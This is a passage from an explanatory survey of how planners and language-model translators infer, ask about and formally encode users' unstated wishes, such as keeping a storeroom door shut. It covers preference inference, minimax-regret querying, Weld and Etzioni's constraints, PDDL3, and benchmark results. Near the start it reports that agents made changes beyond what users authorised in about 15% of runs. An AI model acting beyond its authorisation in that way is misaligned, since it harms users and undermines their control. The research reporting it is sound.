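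The closest available figures come from agents that use software tools directly. *Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) introduces a benchmark of 201 office tasks that records any change an agent makes beyond what the user authorised. Across 11 models, agents made unauthorised changes in 15.2% of all runs and in 12.8% of runs that achieved the requested goal. These changes were most common when the request was ambiguous, but they still occurred in an average of 8.4% of runs on tasks that contained traps but no ambiguity.

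These rates don't apply to planners, because an agent can choose to avoid an action that looks harmful or take one that the task doesn't need, while an optimal planner does neither.

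## Inferring unstated wishes or asking about them

The parcel's owner wants the storeroom door shut but has not said so. The system has to discover this wish before including it in a goal. A language model can guess it from general knowledge, an algorithm can infer it from evidence such as the state of the building, or the system can ask the owner.

### Guesses by language models

In 2023, Xie and colleagues gave GPT-3.5 household requests that left most of the goal open. For "Set the table for two persons", it wrote a suitable goal in all 20 trials, with details such as two cups and two plates. The researchers scored the goals with a loose test, which required all the necessary facts, and a strict test, which also allowed no unnecessary ones. For "Clean up the kitchen", 90% of the goals passed the loose test but only 35% passed the strict one, because the model often added conditions that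 the task did not need.

The model did less well at inferring that an object should stay where it was. When requests had the form "Put Book5 next to Book4. Do not move Book4", 99% of its goals were correct. When the researchers dropped the second sentence, the model wrote goals that required moving both books to a new place. Xie and colleagues call this technically correct but unexpected. A person would probably have left Book4 where it was.

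GPT-3.5 also rarely questioned a request. When asked to put two oranges on a table in a scene without oranges, it declared two new orange objects. The researchers then added an instruction to ask a question if the goal was not achievable. With this instruction, the model pointed out that there were no oranges, but it still accepted a request for a sliced plate.

### A test with hidden goal facts

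GPT-3.5 is long out of date. In *Do You Even Know What I Want?* (November 2026), Sikes and Sreedharan tested newer models on a more formal version of the problem. They generated 500 planning problems, 100 in each of five standard domains, with goals of two to six facts. They then hid one to five facts from each goal and asked a model to name the full goal.

The model's one important clue was the plan the user expected the robot to follow. This plan was optimal for the full goal, but it worked only under the user's beliefs about the initial state, two to four of which were false. The model also received the domain file, the actual initial state, and the user's version of it.

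An optimal plan contains no deletable actions, so any action that the visible goal does not need must serve a hidden fact. If the parcel's owner expects a plan that ends with `close-door`, the owner presumably wants the door shut. But even a perfect reasoner might fail to identify the exact set of hidden facts in some problems, because an action can change several facts at once and some goal facts come about without any extra action. For example, nothing in a parcel plan shows whether the owner also cares about `hand-empty`.

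The most complete results are for two mid-sized open models, Gemma 4 26B and Qwen3.5 27B. Without asking questions, Gemma named exactly the right hidden facts in 8% of problems in Satellite to 32% in Driverlog, and Qwen did so in 15% in Satellite to 56% in Rovers. Partial success was more common. Gemma found 30% to 49% of the individual hidden facts, and Qwen found 44% to 75%.

A second prompt stated that the robot's goal was incomplete and that some goals might be unachievable. With this prompt, neither model recovered the exact hidden set more often in any domain, and both usually did worse.

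In the next experiment, the models wrote questions for the user, about two per problem for Gemma and four for Qwen. Some were general, such as whether the robot should move all the packages or only some. Others concerned a puzzling step in the plan, such as why a rover would calibrate its camera if nobody wanted a picture. Another language model, a version of DeepSeek-R1, was given the full goal and answered as the user. Gemma and Qwen then named the goal again, using the same prompt as before with the answers added.

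The table shows the results first without questions, then with them. A goal counts as correct only if it contains every fact, hidden or visible, and nothing extra.

| Domain | Gemma: goal right | Gemma: facts invented | Qwen: goal right | Qwen: facts invented |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blocks World | 13% → 42% | 19% → 38% | 19% → 27% | 25% → 38% |
| Childsnack | 20% → 18% | 19% → 39% | 24% → 13% | 12% → 51% |
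| Driverlog | 31% → 32% | 7% → 23% | 39% → 31% | 7% → 41% |
| Rovers | 22% → 21% | 22% → 44% | 52% → 37% | 5% → 34% |
| Satellite | 4% → 8% | 17% → 21% | 12% → 11% | 5% → 19% |

Questions helped Gemma a lot in Blocks World but hardly at all in the other four domains. Qwen improved in Blocks World and got worse in the other four. In every domain, both models gave more answers that contained facts the user did not want. The percentages cover only the problems each model finished (61 to 100 per domain), so small differences mean little.

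The simulated user makes these results hard to interpret. It often listed every goal fact, so the other model had little to do but copy the list. It also made false statements, such as "The goal list provided in the problem file is exhaustive". Its prompt contained the goal and the questions but no plan or domain file, so it had to make up answers to questions about the plan. Sikes and Sreedharan did not count these errors. A real user would make different errors and would seldom state a goal in PDDL.

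None of the models asked a question in the first experiment. This is weak evidence that they are unwilling to ask, because the prompt requested a final answer and nobody was there to reply.

The test is also weak evidence about common sense, because the researchers chose the hidden facts at random. A model could not infer from general knowledge about blocks that a user wants block 3 on block 4. The wish about a storeroom door is easier to infer because a model may know that people usually keep such doors shut, but harder because someone who asks for a parcel does not normally provide a plan. We therefore cannot estimate from these results how often a translator would guess the wish about the door.

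### Agents that rarely ask

Tests of agents outside PDDL involve unstated wishes closer to those of everyday life. In *Implicit Intelligence*, Sirdeshmukh and Wetter tested 16 models in 205 simulated situations based on actions available on an iPhone. An agent might have to forward an email thread to a new vendor without passing on internal comments about pricing. The agent did not see the hidden requirement, but it could discover the relevant circumstances by exploring the simulation. The best model, GPT-5.2-pro, met every requirement in 48.3% of the situations.

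The researchers revised situations until a model failed, and kept only those that at least one leading model failed and at least one passed, so the figure does not estimate how often agents miss unstated wishes in normal use. Looking before acting still matters. An agent can open the email thread before forwarding it, whereas a translator has only the information in its prompt.

In AM-Bench, the set of computer tasks by Huang and colleagues, agents asked the user something in 4.9% of runs when the constraints were left out, compared with 31.8% when the goal itself was missing. When the constraints were left out, agents respected them in only 4.7% of runs, and none of those runs completed the work.

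The wording of the requests partly explains the low compliance rate. In a scheduling task that Huang and colleagues print in full, the version without constraints told the agent to use any validation material "that appears useful", although the scoring treated that material as forbidden. An agent that used it was following the request, not overlooking an obvious norm. The low compliance rate therefore overstates how badly agents would handle obvious norms, such as those about a storeroom door.

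An agent without a goal cannot proceed, so it has a reason to ask for one. A missing constraint stops neither the agent nor the planner, which finds a plan with or without it. Asking about unstated constraints therefore has to be a deliberate step, because no failure will prompt it.

Huang and colleagues also estimated how much getting answers would have helped. They assumed that every agent that asked would get complete information and then do as well as it did on the fully specified task. Success would rise from 12.5% to 36.6% when the goal was missing, but only from 0% to 3.2% when the constraints were missing. The second gain is small because very few runs asked about missing constraints, though those that did would have succeeded an estimated 64.8% of the time.

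The software around the model also affected how often agents asked. Averaged over the six incomplete versions, agents running in a program called NullClaw asked in 26.6% of runs, compared with 8.5% to 10.7% for agents in the other three programs. Developers may therefore be able to make agents ask more often without changing the model.

None of these studies includes the strongest models of late 2026. AM-Bench used models from mid-2026, including GPT-5.6 Sol, and Sikes and Sreedharan leave commercial models to future work. Stronger models may well infer more everyday wishes correctly, but they still could not infer a preference that is peculiar to one owner and not hinted at in the prompt.

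### Evidence in the state of the world

*Preferences Implicit in the State of the World* (Shah, Krasheninnikov et al., 2019) observes that people have usually been acting in a place before a robot arrives, so the state of that place can sometimes reveal their unstated wishes. If a fragile vase stands unbroken where a person called Alice often walks, she has probably been taking care not to break it. The robot can infer that it should be careful with the vase too, even if Alice only tells it to go to the door.

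Their algorithm works in four steps:

1. It assumes that Alice acted for T steps before the robot arrived, and that she mostly chose actions that served her preferences. A list of weights θ represents these preferences, for example a negative weight on broken vases.
2. For a given θ, it calculates how likely Alice was to leave the world in the state s₀ that the robot now sees. This means adding up the probabilities of all the histories h that end in s₀: p(s₀ | θ) = Σ p(h | θ).
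3. It looks for the weights that make s₀ most likely, taking into account any prior beliefs about them.
4. It adds these weights to those of the stated task, multiplied by a factor λ, and the robot plans for the sum.

Here is a simplified version for the storeroom door. Suppose that people who want the door shut leave it shut 95% of the time, and people who don't care leave it shut 30% of the time. Before looking, the robot considers both attitudes equally likely. It finds the door shut, so the probability that the owner wants it shut becomes

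0.95 / (0.95 + 0.30) = 0.76.

If nobody has used the storeroom since the builders left, both attitudes predict a shut door equally well, and the probability stays at 0.5.

Evidence is stronger when damage is irreversible. Suppose a careless person has a 10% chance of breaking a vase on each trip past it, and a careful person never breaks it. The chance that the vase survives 20 careless trips is 0.9²⁰, or about 12%. If we again start from even odds, finding the vase intact after 20 trips raises the probability that people have been careful to 89%. A door's position reflects only the last visit, because each visitor can open or shut it.

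The evidence also depends on whether an action leaves traces. *Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (2020) gives the example of an untrodden carpet, from which a robot can infer that people avoid walking on it. This inference works only if the carpet shows footprints, because otherwise it looks the same whatever people want.

Shah and colleagues tried their algorithm in small grid worlds. The robot avoided the vase, and the algorithm also learned that some side effects are welcome. In one world, a toy train was running and one of two batteries was gone, so the algorithm inferred that Alice was happy to use up batteries to keep the train going. The algorithm failed when the vase stood far from any route Alice would have taken. The unbroken vase was then no evidence of her wishes, and the robot walked through it. When the robot did not know where Alice had started, the algorithm considered more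 routes, including some that would have broken the vase, and the robot avoided it.

The parcel is in the storeroom, presumably because someone put it there, so the algorithm may infer that the owner wants it to stay, which conflicts with the request to move it. Adding the two sets of weights lets one override the other, but how much of the inferred preference remains then depends on λ. Shah and colleagues acknowledge that such conflicts can arise, and suggest separating the tasks that people were pursuing from the conditions they respected throughout, or telling the user about the conflict and asking what they want.

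The original algorithm also needs an exact model of how the world works and a hand-written list of relevant features. A PDDL domain provides much of this, but it doesn't record how people behave. Lindner, Shah and colleagues (2021), in *Learning What To Do by Simulating the Past*, replaced the hand-written parts with learned ones and reproduced a movement skill in a physics simulator from a single observed state. The simulator is a more complex setting than a grid, but the experiment involved learning a skill rather than learning which things to leave alone.

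### Choosing what to ask

Asking avoids some of this guesswork, but a building may have hundreds of things that a robot could change. Shun Zhang, Durfee and Singh (2018), in *Minimax-Regret Querying on Side Effects for Safe Optimality*, call asking about each one "unbearably tedious". They sort the features of the world into free (the robot may change them), locked (it may not) and unknown. The robot treats unknown features as locked until the user says otherwise, so a badly chosen question can make it slow but not unsafe.

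Their method first finds the features worth asking about. It computes the best plan assuming every unknown feature is free to change, and lists the ones the plan changes. It then locks some of those features, computes the best plan again, and adds any newly changed features to the list. It repeats this until it has tried locking every combination of listed features and finds no new ones. In one of their examples, a robot has to reach a switch in a room with carpets, boxes and doors. A carpet, two boxes and one door are relevant, but a third box and another door are not, because no best plan changes them.

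Next, the method chooses a question about at most k of these features. Let Q be the features in the question and C the features that the user would in fact allow the robot to change. After the answer, the robot can change the free features and those in both Q and C. Let u(Q, C) be the value of its best plan under these rules. The maximum regret of Q is

MR(Q) = max [u(Q′, C) − u(Q, C)],

where the maximum covers every other question Q′ of the same size and every possible C. It measures how much worse Q could turn out than the best alternative. The robot asks the question with the smallest maximum regret.

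Applied strictly, the method leaves the robot no safe plan for fetching the parcel, because the robot has to open the door and the door is an unknown feature. Zhang, Durfee and Singh discuss an extension that fits better, in which the robot may change a "revertible" feature during the task but must restore it by the end. The door can reasonably be treated as revertible, because nobody can fetch the parcel without opening it. The remaining question is whether the robot may leave the door open.

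Suppose there is also a clean carpet on the way to the storeroom, and going round it adds four actions. The robot may ask one question, about either the door or the carpet. The table gives the number of actions in its plan after the answer.

| What the owner would allow | Robot asks about the door | Robot asks about the carpet |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 10 | 10 |
| Leaving the door open | 9 | 10 |
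| Crossing the carpet | 10 | 6 |
| Both | 9 | 6 |

If the robot asks about the door, it may take four more actions than if it had asked about the carpet. If it asks about the carpet, it takes at most one more than if it had asked about the door, so it asks about the carpet and shuts the door without asking. Zhang, Durfee and Singh report a similar result in their example, where closing a door takes only one extra step.

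They tested the method in 1,500 random grid worlds with ten carpets each. It always found a question with the smallest maximum regret, and did so faster than a search through every possible question. Its advantage over a simpler heuristic was largest when the robot could ask about only four of ten relevant features. The basic version assumes that the answer about one feature reveals nothing about the others, but in a real building, an owner who objects to one open door probably objects to others.

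### Starting from what the user expects

In Mechergui and Sreedharan's *Goal Alignment*, the user gives the robot a goal and a plan that the user believes would achieve it. The robot may be unable to carry out the plan. In the tea example, the user's plan involves climbing a ladder to reach the good leaves, which the robot cannot do. The plan is still useful because it shows what the user expects the world to look like at the end.

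The version of their algorithm from 2023 works as follows:

1. It runs the user's plan in the user's own model of the world. The intended goal must be part of the resulting state.
2. If the robot can reach a state that contains all the facts in that expected state, it does so and asks nothing.
3. Otherwise, the algorithm ranks the facts outside the stated goal by how useful a question about each would be, and asks about the top one.
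4. If the user cares about the fact, it joins the goal. If the robot cannot achieve the enlarged goal, the algorithm reports that no plan exists.
5. If the user does not care, the algorithm drops the fact and checks whether the robot can now achieve all the others. If so, it stops asking. If not, it goes on to the next fact.

The ranking depends partly on how likely the user is to want each fact f. For this, the algorithm compares the cost of the user's plan, C(π), with the cost of the best plan for the stated goal plus f, C(π_f):

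p(f) ∝ e^(−β|C(π) − C(π_f)|).

The algorithm gives f a high probability if wanting f would explain the length of the user's plan. The number β controls how strongly the algorithm assumes that people plan efficiently.

Suppose the parcel's owner believes that the storeroom door shuts by itself. The owner expects a five-action plan, after which the parcel and the robot are in the hall, the gripper is empty and the door is shut. The robot knows that the door stays open, but it can reach the same final state in six actions, and it does so without asking. If the owner expected to find the door open, the robot would leave it open, also without asking.

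If the battery had only enough charge for five actions, the robot could not meet all the first owner's expectations. The algorithm would then ask the owner about facts such as `door-shut`. If the owner didn't mind an open door, the robot would go ahead. Otherwise, it would report that it could not do the task.

Mechergui and Sreedharan tested the algorithm on 25 competition problems, removing one fact from each goal. It needed no questions in 13 of them. In the other 12, it asked between 2.6 and 29.3 questions on average, with the highest average for a rover problem with 55 candidate facts. Few people would answer 29 questions about one task. In Blocks World, the algorithm asked about nearly every candidate.

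According to Sikes and Sreedharan, the version that Mechergui and Sreedharan published in 2024 makes questions to the user part of the planning problem. The robot's plan can include actions that query the user as well as actions that change the world, and an optimal plan achieves all the user's goals with as few queries as possible.

Both versions rely on knowing what the user believes about the robot, which is a strong assumption when the user types only one sentence. These beliefs affect what the user leaves out. In *Expectation Alignment*, Mechergui and Sreedharan note that people may not mention an outcome they wrongly think is impossible, such as a robot jumping onto a table.

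### Whether to ask about the door

When the robot's battery is fully charged, it shuts the door without asking the parcel's owner under both querying methods. Whether this is the best policy depends on how likely the owner is to want the door shut and on how much trouble a question causes.

The discussion of goals with all else equal described two owners. With the parcel in the hall, both valued a shut door at 3. The owner with food valued an open door at −2, and the owner with the trolley valued it at 4. Let p be the probability that the robot is working for the owner with food. Leaving the door open has an expected value of 4 − 6p, and shutting it has a value of 3. If the robot asks and gets a truthful answer, the expected value is 4 − p, minus the owner's trouble in answering.

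| p | Leave it open | Shut it | Ask, ignoring the trouble | Most trouble worth causing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 3.70 | 3 | 3.95 | 0.25 |
| 0.17 | 3.00 | 3 | 3.83 | 0.83 |
| 0.50 | 1.00 | 3 | 3.50 | 0.50 |
| 0.76 | −0.56 | 3 | 3.24 | 0.24 |
| 0.90 | −1.40 | 3 | 3.10 | 0.10 |

The last column shows how much better asking is than the better of the other two options. Asking is most valuable when p is about one in six, where leaving the door open and shutting it are equally good. When p is 0.76, the probability inferred from the shut door, the robot should shut the door without asking unless a question is very little trouble.

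The table also shows why a guess at this constraint does not have to be very reliable. Wrongly shutting the door carries a penalty of 1 for the owner with the trolley, while wrongly leaving it open carries a penalty of 5 for the owner with food. Under Sikes and Sreedharan's scoring, a missed fact and an invented one are equally bad, because either makes the whole answer wrong, but for the parcel's owner an invented `door-shut` would be a much smaller mistake than a missing one.

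This is not true of every constraint. An invented `seal-intact` constraint can leave the owner without the parcel, but the planner's failure gives the system a reason to ask whether it may break the seal. An invented constraint that only makes the robot take a longer route may go unnoticed for months. A missed constraint also produces no warning, and a seal broken as a result cannot be restored.

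Language models and planners could share this task. A model could estimate how likely people are to care about a door or a seal, and a planner could calculate how much extra work it would take to leave each one as it was. If it would take little, the robot leaves the thing alone. If it would take a lot, or no plan can do it, the robot asks, provided the user might plausibly care. This would keep the number of questions down because most features of a building never come up. It would also avoid asking a model to name the exact goal, which Gemma and Qwen did poorly. The studies described here did not test this combination.

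Asking is worth more if the owner's answer also applies to later errands. At p = 0.90, a question gains only 0.1 for one parcel but 5 over 50 parcels, and the owner has to answer only once. The robot can reuse the answer of an owner who always keeps food in the storeroom. But the owner with the trolley may want the door open today and shut tomorrow, so an earlier answer could mislead the robot.

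## Writing "leave it alone" as a formal constraint

Suppose the owner tells the robot, in answer to its question, that the storeroom door should be shut afterwards. Someone still has to write that request in a form the planner can use. Adding a fact to the goal constrains only the final state, but planning researchers have had more expressive ways to write such requests since the 1990s.

### Dont-disturb and restore

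In *The First Law of Robotics*, Weld and Etzioni (1994) describe a software agent that is told to bring disk use below 90% and does so by deleting irreplaceable LaTeX files without backing them up. They consider giving such an agent a numerical value for every outcome, but finding the best plan can then require examining every possible plan. They instead propose two kinds of constraint that an ordinary planner can check while it plans.

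The first is `dont-disturb`. Let W₀ be the initial state and Wⱼ the state after the plan's j-th action. A plan of n actions satisfies dont-disturb(C) if, for every j from 1 to n and every way θ of filling in the variables in C with objects,

if W₀ ⊨ Cθ, then Wⱼ ⊨ Cθ.

The symbol ⊨ means that the condition is true in that state. Anything that satisfies C at the start must still satisfy it after every action. For the disk, C could require each file to be on tape or still exist. The agent may then delete only files that have a backup.

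The second kind, `restore`, is weaker. It applies only to the final state Wₙ, and it gives way to the goal G:

if W₀ ⊨ Cθ, then Wₙ ⊨ Cθ or G ⊨ ¬Cθ.

Weld and Etzioni rank `dont-disturb` above the goal and the goal above `restore`. An agent should therefore refuse an order to free disk space if it can do so only by deleting files that have no backup, but it should carry out an order even if the only way to do so leaves a file uncompressed.

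"Leave the door alone" could mean either dont-disturb(¬door-open) or restore(¬door-open). If a translator picks dont-disturb, the more literal reading, the owner cannot get the parcel, because the robot cannot enter the storeroom without opening the door. Under restore, the robot may open the door but has to shut it again, which gives the six-action plan.

Both definitions refer to the initial state, which a conjunctive goal cannot do. A translator can therefore write both restore(door-open) and restore(¬door-open) without information about whether the door starts open or shut. Only one will apply, and the door will end up as it began. Referring to the initial state also keeps any set of `dont-disturb` constraints consistent, since a robot that does nothing satisfies them all.

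The exception in `restore` is narrower than it looks. For example, the goal `parcel-in-hall` does not logically entail ¬`parcel-in-store` unless the planning model includes a rule that a parcel cannot be in two places, and Weld and Etzioni leave such rules out of their models. Read strictly, the definition therefore makes every plan that fetches the parcel a violation of `restore(parcel-in-store)`. In practice, their planner would fail to find a plan because of how it searches.

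### How a planner keeps to them

The planner builds up a plan one action at a time. Before it adds an action, it compares each effect with each `dont-disturb` constraint and works out when the effect would break the constraint. Deleting a file, for instance, breaks the backup constraint only if the file is not on tape. If the planner finds a possible violation, it has four responses:

1. **Disavow.** If the effect was already true at the start, the action causes no new harm, and the planner adds it.
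2. **Confront.** Some effects happen only under a certain condition. The planner can add the action along with a subgoal that makes the condition false at that moment.
3. **Evade.** The planner can make sure that the constraint still holds after the action, for example by copying the file to tape first.
4. **Refuse.** Otherwise the planner rejects the action and looks for another.

For the disk, disavowing fails because the file exists at the start, and confronting fails because deletion always removes it. The remaining options are to back up the file or leave it where it is. For the storeroom door, only refusal works, because the door starts shut, the action always opens it, and the constraint has no alternative like "or on tape" that the robot could bring about instead.

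Each check is fast, taking time proportional to the number of effects times the length of the constraint. Weld and Etzioni could not predict how the checks would affect the overall search, because refusing actions leaves fewer options to explore but may make the planner search much deeper for a plan or never stop.

The planner handles `restore` in two phases. It first finds a plan for the goal, ignoring tidiness. It then adds a clean-up goal for each thing the plan disturbs and extends the plan to achieve as many of these goals as it can, abandoning the rest. In the parcel problem, the first phase finds the five-action plan. The second adds `close-door` and would abandon `restore(parcel-in-store)`, which is sensible. Weld and Etzioni expected the method to work well in kitchens and on computers, where most actions are easy to reverse.

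It works less well for the sealed front entrance. If the front is the shorter way in, the first phase may produce a plan that goes through it and breaks the seal. The second phase cannot repair a seal, so it drops the clean-up goal, even though the robot could have used the back entrance. Weld and Etzioni acknowledge this kind of failure and note that reconsidering the first phase could mean searching through every way of reaching the goal. Like putting `seal-intact` in the goal, the stricter `dont-disturb(seal-intact)` makes the robot refuse the task if there is no back entrance. Neither constraint can express a preference for keeping the seal intact when possible.

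### Trajectory constraints in PDDL3

PDDL itself acquired constraints of this sort for the planning competition of 2006. Gerevini and Long (2006), in *Preferences and Soft Constraints in PDDL3*, let modellers state conditions on the whole sequence of states S₀, S₁, …, Sₙ that a plan passes through:

- `(always φ)` requires φ to be true in every state.
- `(sometime φ)` requires φ to be true in at least one state.
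- `(at-most-once φ)` allows φ to be true during one unbroken stretch of states at most.
- `(at end φ)` requires φ to be true in Sₙ, like an ordinary goal.

Others combine two conditions or set a deadline. These constraints go in a block of their own, separate from the goal. Here is what each version of the door wish does to the parcel problem:

| Constraint | Shortest valid plan |
|---|---|
| `(at end (not (door-open)))` | 6 actions |
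| `(always (not (door-open)))` | none |
| `(sometime (not (door-open)))` | 5 actions |
| `(at-most-once (door-open))` | 5 actions |
| `(sometime-after (door-open) (not (door-open)))` | 6 actions |
| `(always-within 2 (door-open) (not (door-open)))` | 8 actions |

The `sometime` version is useless because the door is shut at the start. The `at-most-once` version permits the five-action plan, in which the door opens once and stays open, and rules out the eight-action plan, in which it opens twice. It would suit an owner who doesn't want the door opened repeatedly. The `sometime-after` constraint requires the door to be shut at some point after any state in which it is open, which amounts to requiring that it end up shut.

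The last line solves the problem of the refrigerated storeroom by requiring that whenever the door is open, it is shut again within two actions. The robot therefore has to close it after going in and again after coming out. This needs no extra fluent and no change to the actions.

PDDL3 can also express other requirements that a plain goal cannot. If a room is off limits during a meeting, `always` keeps the robot out. If the robot should knock before it enters, and the domain has a fluent `knocked`, then `(sometime-before (robot-in-store) (knocked))` rejects a plan in which it knocks only after entering.

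PDDL3 lacks a comparison with the initial state, so someone who writes `(at end (not (door-open)))` must know that the door was shut to begin with. The `always` operator also applies to the initial state, so if a previous robot has already broken the seal, `(always (seal-intact))` makes every task impossible, whereas `dont-disturb(seal-intact)` imposes no constraint.

### Preferences and penalties

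A preference is a soft goal or soft constraint with a name. A plan may violate it and still be valid, but the metric can add a penalty for doing so:

```
(:goal (and (parcel-in-hall)
            (preference tidy (not (door-open)))))
(:metric minimize
  (+ (total-cost) (* 3 (is-violated tidy))))
```

If each action adds 1 to a plan's score and lower scores are better, the five-action plan scores 5 + 3 = 8 and the six-action plan scores 6, so an optimal planner chooses the plan that shuts the door. Any penalty above 1 has the same result.

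Preferences also come closest to what the user wants for the seal. If breaking it carries a penalty of 100, the robot takes any detour that adds less than 100 to the plan's metric. If there is no back entrance, the robot still has a valid plan, and the violation is recorded. A system could check that record and ask the user before the robot sets off.

Somebody has to choose the penalty, though. To make tidiness always outweigh speed, it must exceed the largest possible saving, which may be unknown. Gerevini and Long suggest a way round this, which is to minimise

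(number of violations) + 1 − 1/(total time).

The time-dependent term is always below 1, so saving time can never make up for a violation. If each action takes one unit of time, the five-action plan scores 1 + 1 − 1/5 = 1.8 and the six-action plan 1 − 1/6 ≈ 0.83. With hard constraints for `dont-disturb` and preferences for `restore`, this reproduces Weld and Etzioni's order of priority. It also avoids the mistake with the seal, because an optimal planner compares both entrances before committing to either. However, it requires the search for a best plan that Weld and Etzioni wanted to avoid.

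The position of `forall` in a PDDL preference also matters. Suppose ten doors should end up shut. With `forall` inside the preference, a single preference covers all ten doors and counts as one violation however many are open, so after the robot leaves one open, leaving others open adds no penalty. With `forall` outside, there are ten preferences with the same name, and each open door counts as a violation. PDDL3.0 has no degrees of violation within a single preference. If the owner prefers that a door never be open, opening it briefly incurs the same penalty as leaving it open throughout.

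### What constraints cost the planner

Many planners do not support these features. The reference site planning.wiki rates support for PDDL3 constraints as medium and their use as low, and *Symbolic Search for Optimal Planning with Expressive Extensions* (Speck, 2022) notes that most classical planners do not handle competing goals of different value. The usual workaround is to compile the constraints away, which means using a program to rewrite the problem as an ordinary one with the same solutions.

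*Classical Planning with Avoid Conditions* (Steinmetz, Hoffmann and colleagues, 2022) measured how well this works for the simplest case. An avoid condition is a formula that must be false in every state of the plan, which is equivalent to applying `always` to its negation. The paper compared three compilations with a planner that discards any state in which the formula is true. The most obvious compilation adds the negated formula to the goal and to the preconditions of every action. The second tracks violations with a small automaton, and the third defines a new fact, "avoid", that the planner derives from the others. The last row of the table shows the best of several methods that also try to recognise when a violation has become inevitable. Each run had a 30-minute limit.

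| Method | Plans found, any quality (573 tasks) | Optimal plans found (573 tasks) | Proved impossible (290 tasks) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extra preconditions | 43 | 34 | 37 |
| Automaton | 93 | 110 | 40 |
| Derived fact | 152 | not supported | 65 |
| Discarding bad states | 271 | 192 | 83 |
| Best prediction method | 279 | 198 | 139 |

The compilations did badly mainly because many of the avoid conditions were large formulas. Rewriting them into the form the planner needs can make them exponentially longer, and the first method repeats this rewriting for every action. A short condition such as "the robot is in the meeting room" would not cause this problem. The study also did not run the same tasks without their avoid conditions, so its results are better evidence of how clumsy handling of a constraint affects planning than of how the constraint itself does.

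The last column matters most when someone has guessed or misunderstood a wish. An overly strict constraint can make a task impossible, and the system can ask the user about it only if it detects the impossibility. Even the best method proved impossibility in fewer than half of the impossible tasks. In the rest, the planner ran out of time or memory, which can also happen when a task is solvable but hard, so the system can't tell the two cases apart. A user waiting for a parcel might never learn that a rule about doors made the delivery impossible.

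Constraints can also make the plan much longer. In an example from *LexiCon* (Mantenoglou, Hazra and colleagues, 2025), an agent has to reach a red ball in a set of connected rooms. Four actions are enough without constraints, but with three constraints, one of which is that a green door must always stay locked, the shortest plan has 14. *LexiCon* chooses constraints that lengthen the plan, so this increase is not typical. Such constraints are also hard for language models that plan without a planner. On blocks problems, OpenAI's o3 found an optimal plan 76% of the time with one constraint and never with ten. o3 dates from 2025, but its results give some reason to let the language model write the constraint and leave the search to a planner.

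### Whether language models can write the constraints

Even when the user has stated a constraint, the translator has to express it correctly. In *CaStL*, Guo, Kingston and Kavraki (2024) asked GPT-4o to translate robot instructions such as "Do not move the orange blocks". They report, without giving a figure, that models seldom succeeded in writing PDDL's constraints block directly, and they attribute this to the block's rarity in training data. Their system therefore had GPT-4o write only the goal in PDDL and write short Python programs that passed the other constraints to the planner.

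The system first sorted the user's wishes into conditions that must hold at the end of the plan, conditions that must hold throughout it, and conditions that must become true before some action. A version without this step often invented constraints for requests that had none. With the sorting step, the system produced correct plans under whole-plan constraints in 100% of trials in both house environments, 82% in both kitchen environments, and 100% and 55% in the two blocks environments. Each task had only 11 trials, so one trial changes the success rate by about nine percentage points.

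The prompts contained worked examples from the same domain as the task. When Guo and colleagues instead used examples about blocks for the kitchen tasks, success with whole-plan constraints fell to 18% and 27%. Some of the failures came from confusing a condition with its negation. This mistake is serious for a rule about doors, because the planner would then keep a door open that should stay shut.

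A year later, Huang, Mohan and colleagues (2025) ran a larger test in *Language Model as Planner and Formalizer under Constraints*. They built a benchmark called CoPE by adding one sentence to standard planning tasks. They wrote 100 constraints for Blocks World and 100 for CoinCollector, in which an agent looks for a coin in a house, and paired each with one problem. The constraints changed the initial situation, the goal, the permitted actions or the permitted states. Examples are "Do not stack block1 on top of block2" and "You must visit the corridor before the pantry."

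The model wrote the domain and problem files, a planner solved them, and VAL tested the plan against correct files that included the constraint. In one set-up, the model wrote everything at once. In another, it wrote the files without the constraint, then edited them to add it. The table shows the share of correct plans, first without the extra sentence and then with it.

| Language and set-up | Blocks World, Gemini-3-Flash | Blocks World, DeepSeek-R1 | CoinCollector, Gemini-3-Flash | CoinCollector, DeepSeek-R1 |
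|---|---|---|---|---|
| PDDL, all at once | 97% → 60% | 69% → 40% | 90% → 52% | 65% → 26% |
| PDDL, by editing | 97% → 74% | 75% → 42% | 88% → 57% | 62% → 39% |
| PDDL3, all at once | 95% → 58% | 61% → 29% | 93% → 48% | 54% → 21% |
| PDDL3, by editing | 100% → 61% | 61% → 32% | 92% → 45% | 60% → 30% |

PDDL3 can express the constraint about the corridor and the pantry in one `sometime-before` line, whereas the correct PDDL file needs three new predicates and changes to the `move` action. Despite this shorter notation, the models made more syntax errors in PDDL3 and sometimes left out the constraints block or misused it. In PDDL3, they did worst on constraints about states, the kind it was designed for. When Gemini-3-Flash could also correct its files up to three times using error messages, the gap in Blocks World narrowed to 74% for PDDL3 against 76% for PDDL, and PDDL3 slightly overtook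 PDDL in CoinCollector. Much of that model's difficulty therefore seems to have been with the notation.

These results look much worse than those of Balyo and colleagues for ordinary goals, but the models in Balyo and colleagues' work wrote only a goal for an existing domain. Some of the added sentences in CoPE also contradict the task instead of restricting it. In one example, the user asks to reverse a red and a blue block, then asks in the added sentence for all three blocks to be on the table. The reference plan puts them on the table without reversing the two. A model that included both requests would fail without having ignored a constraint.

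Even so, the drop is too large and too regular to dismiss, and it grew when the researchers replaced the familiar names in Blocks World with meaningless ones. Gemini-3-Flash then fell from 100% to 31% in PDDL, or to 55% with editing. Newer models probably do better, and "the door should be shut at the end" is easier than most of these constraints. But a wish that the user has stated may still be lost or changed before it reaches the planner.

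### Standing rules

A rule that applies to every request can go in the domain file. Gerevini and Long allow constraints there for safety conditions, legal requirements and operating procedures that every plan must respect. An expert could write "storeroom doors end up shut" there once, and a translator that writes only goals or problem files could not drop the rule by accident.

The expert who writes the domain file knows its fluents and can test a rule on sample tasks, but may not know how the building works. A building manager does, but probably cannot write PDDL. A language model could draft the rule once for both of them to check, which is a better use of an unreliable translator than having it draft the rule again for every errand. Personal wishes need a separate set of rules for each user. Weld and Etzioni objected to building safety into an agent's reactions partly because people have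 different notions of harm, and the same objection applies to a single list for a whole building.

Exceptions are harder, because a goal cannot pass on a permission such as "You can leave the door open." If the owner with the trolley asks for the door to be open, the goal contradicts a hard rule that it end up shut and no plan exists, whereas `restore` would give way. One solution is to build the exception into the rule with an extra fluent:

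```
(:constraints
  (at end (or (not (door-open))
              (door-may-stay-open))))
```

No action changes `door-may-stay-open`. It is false by default, and the translator lists it in the initial state only when the user waives the rule. The planner can then leave the door open but does not have to. Alternatively, the rule could be written as a preference, and the translator could remove its penalty from the metric for that one request.

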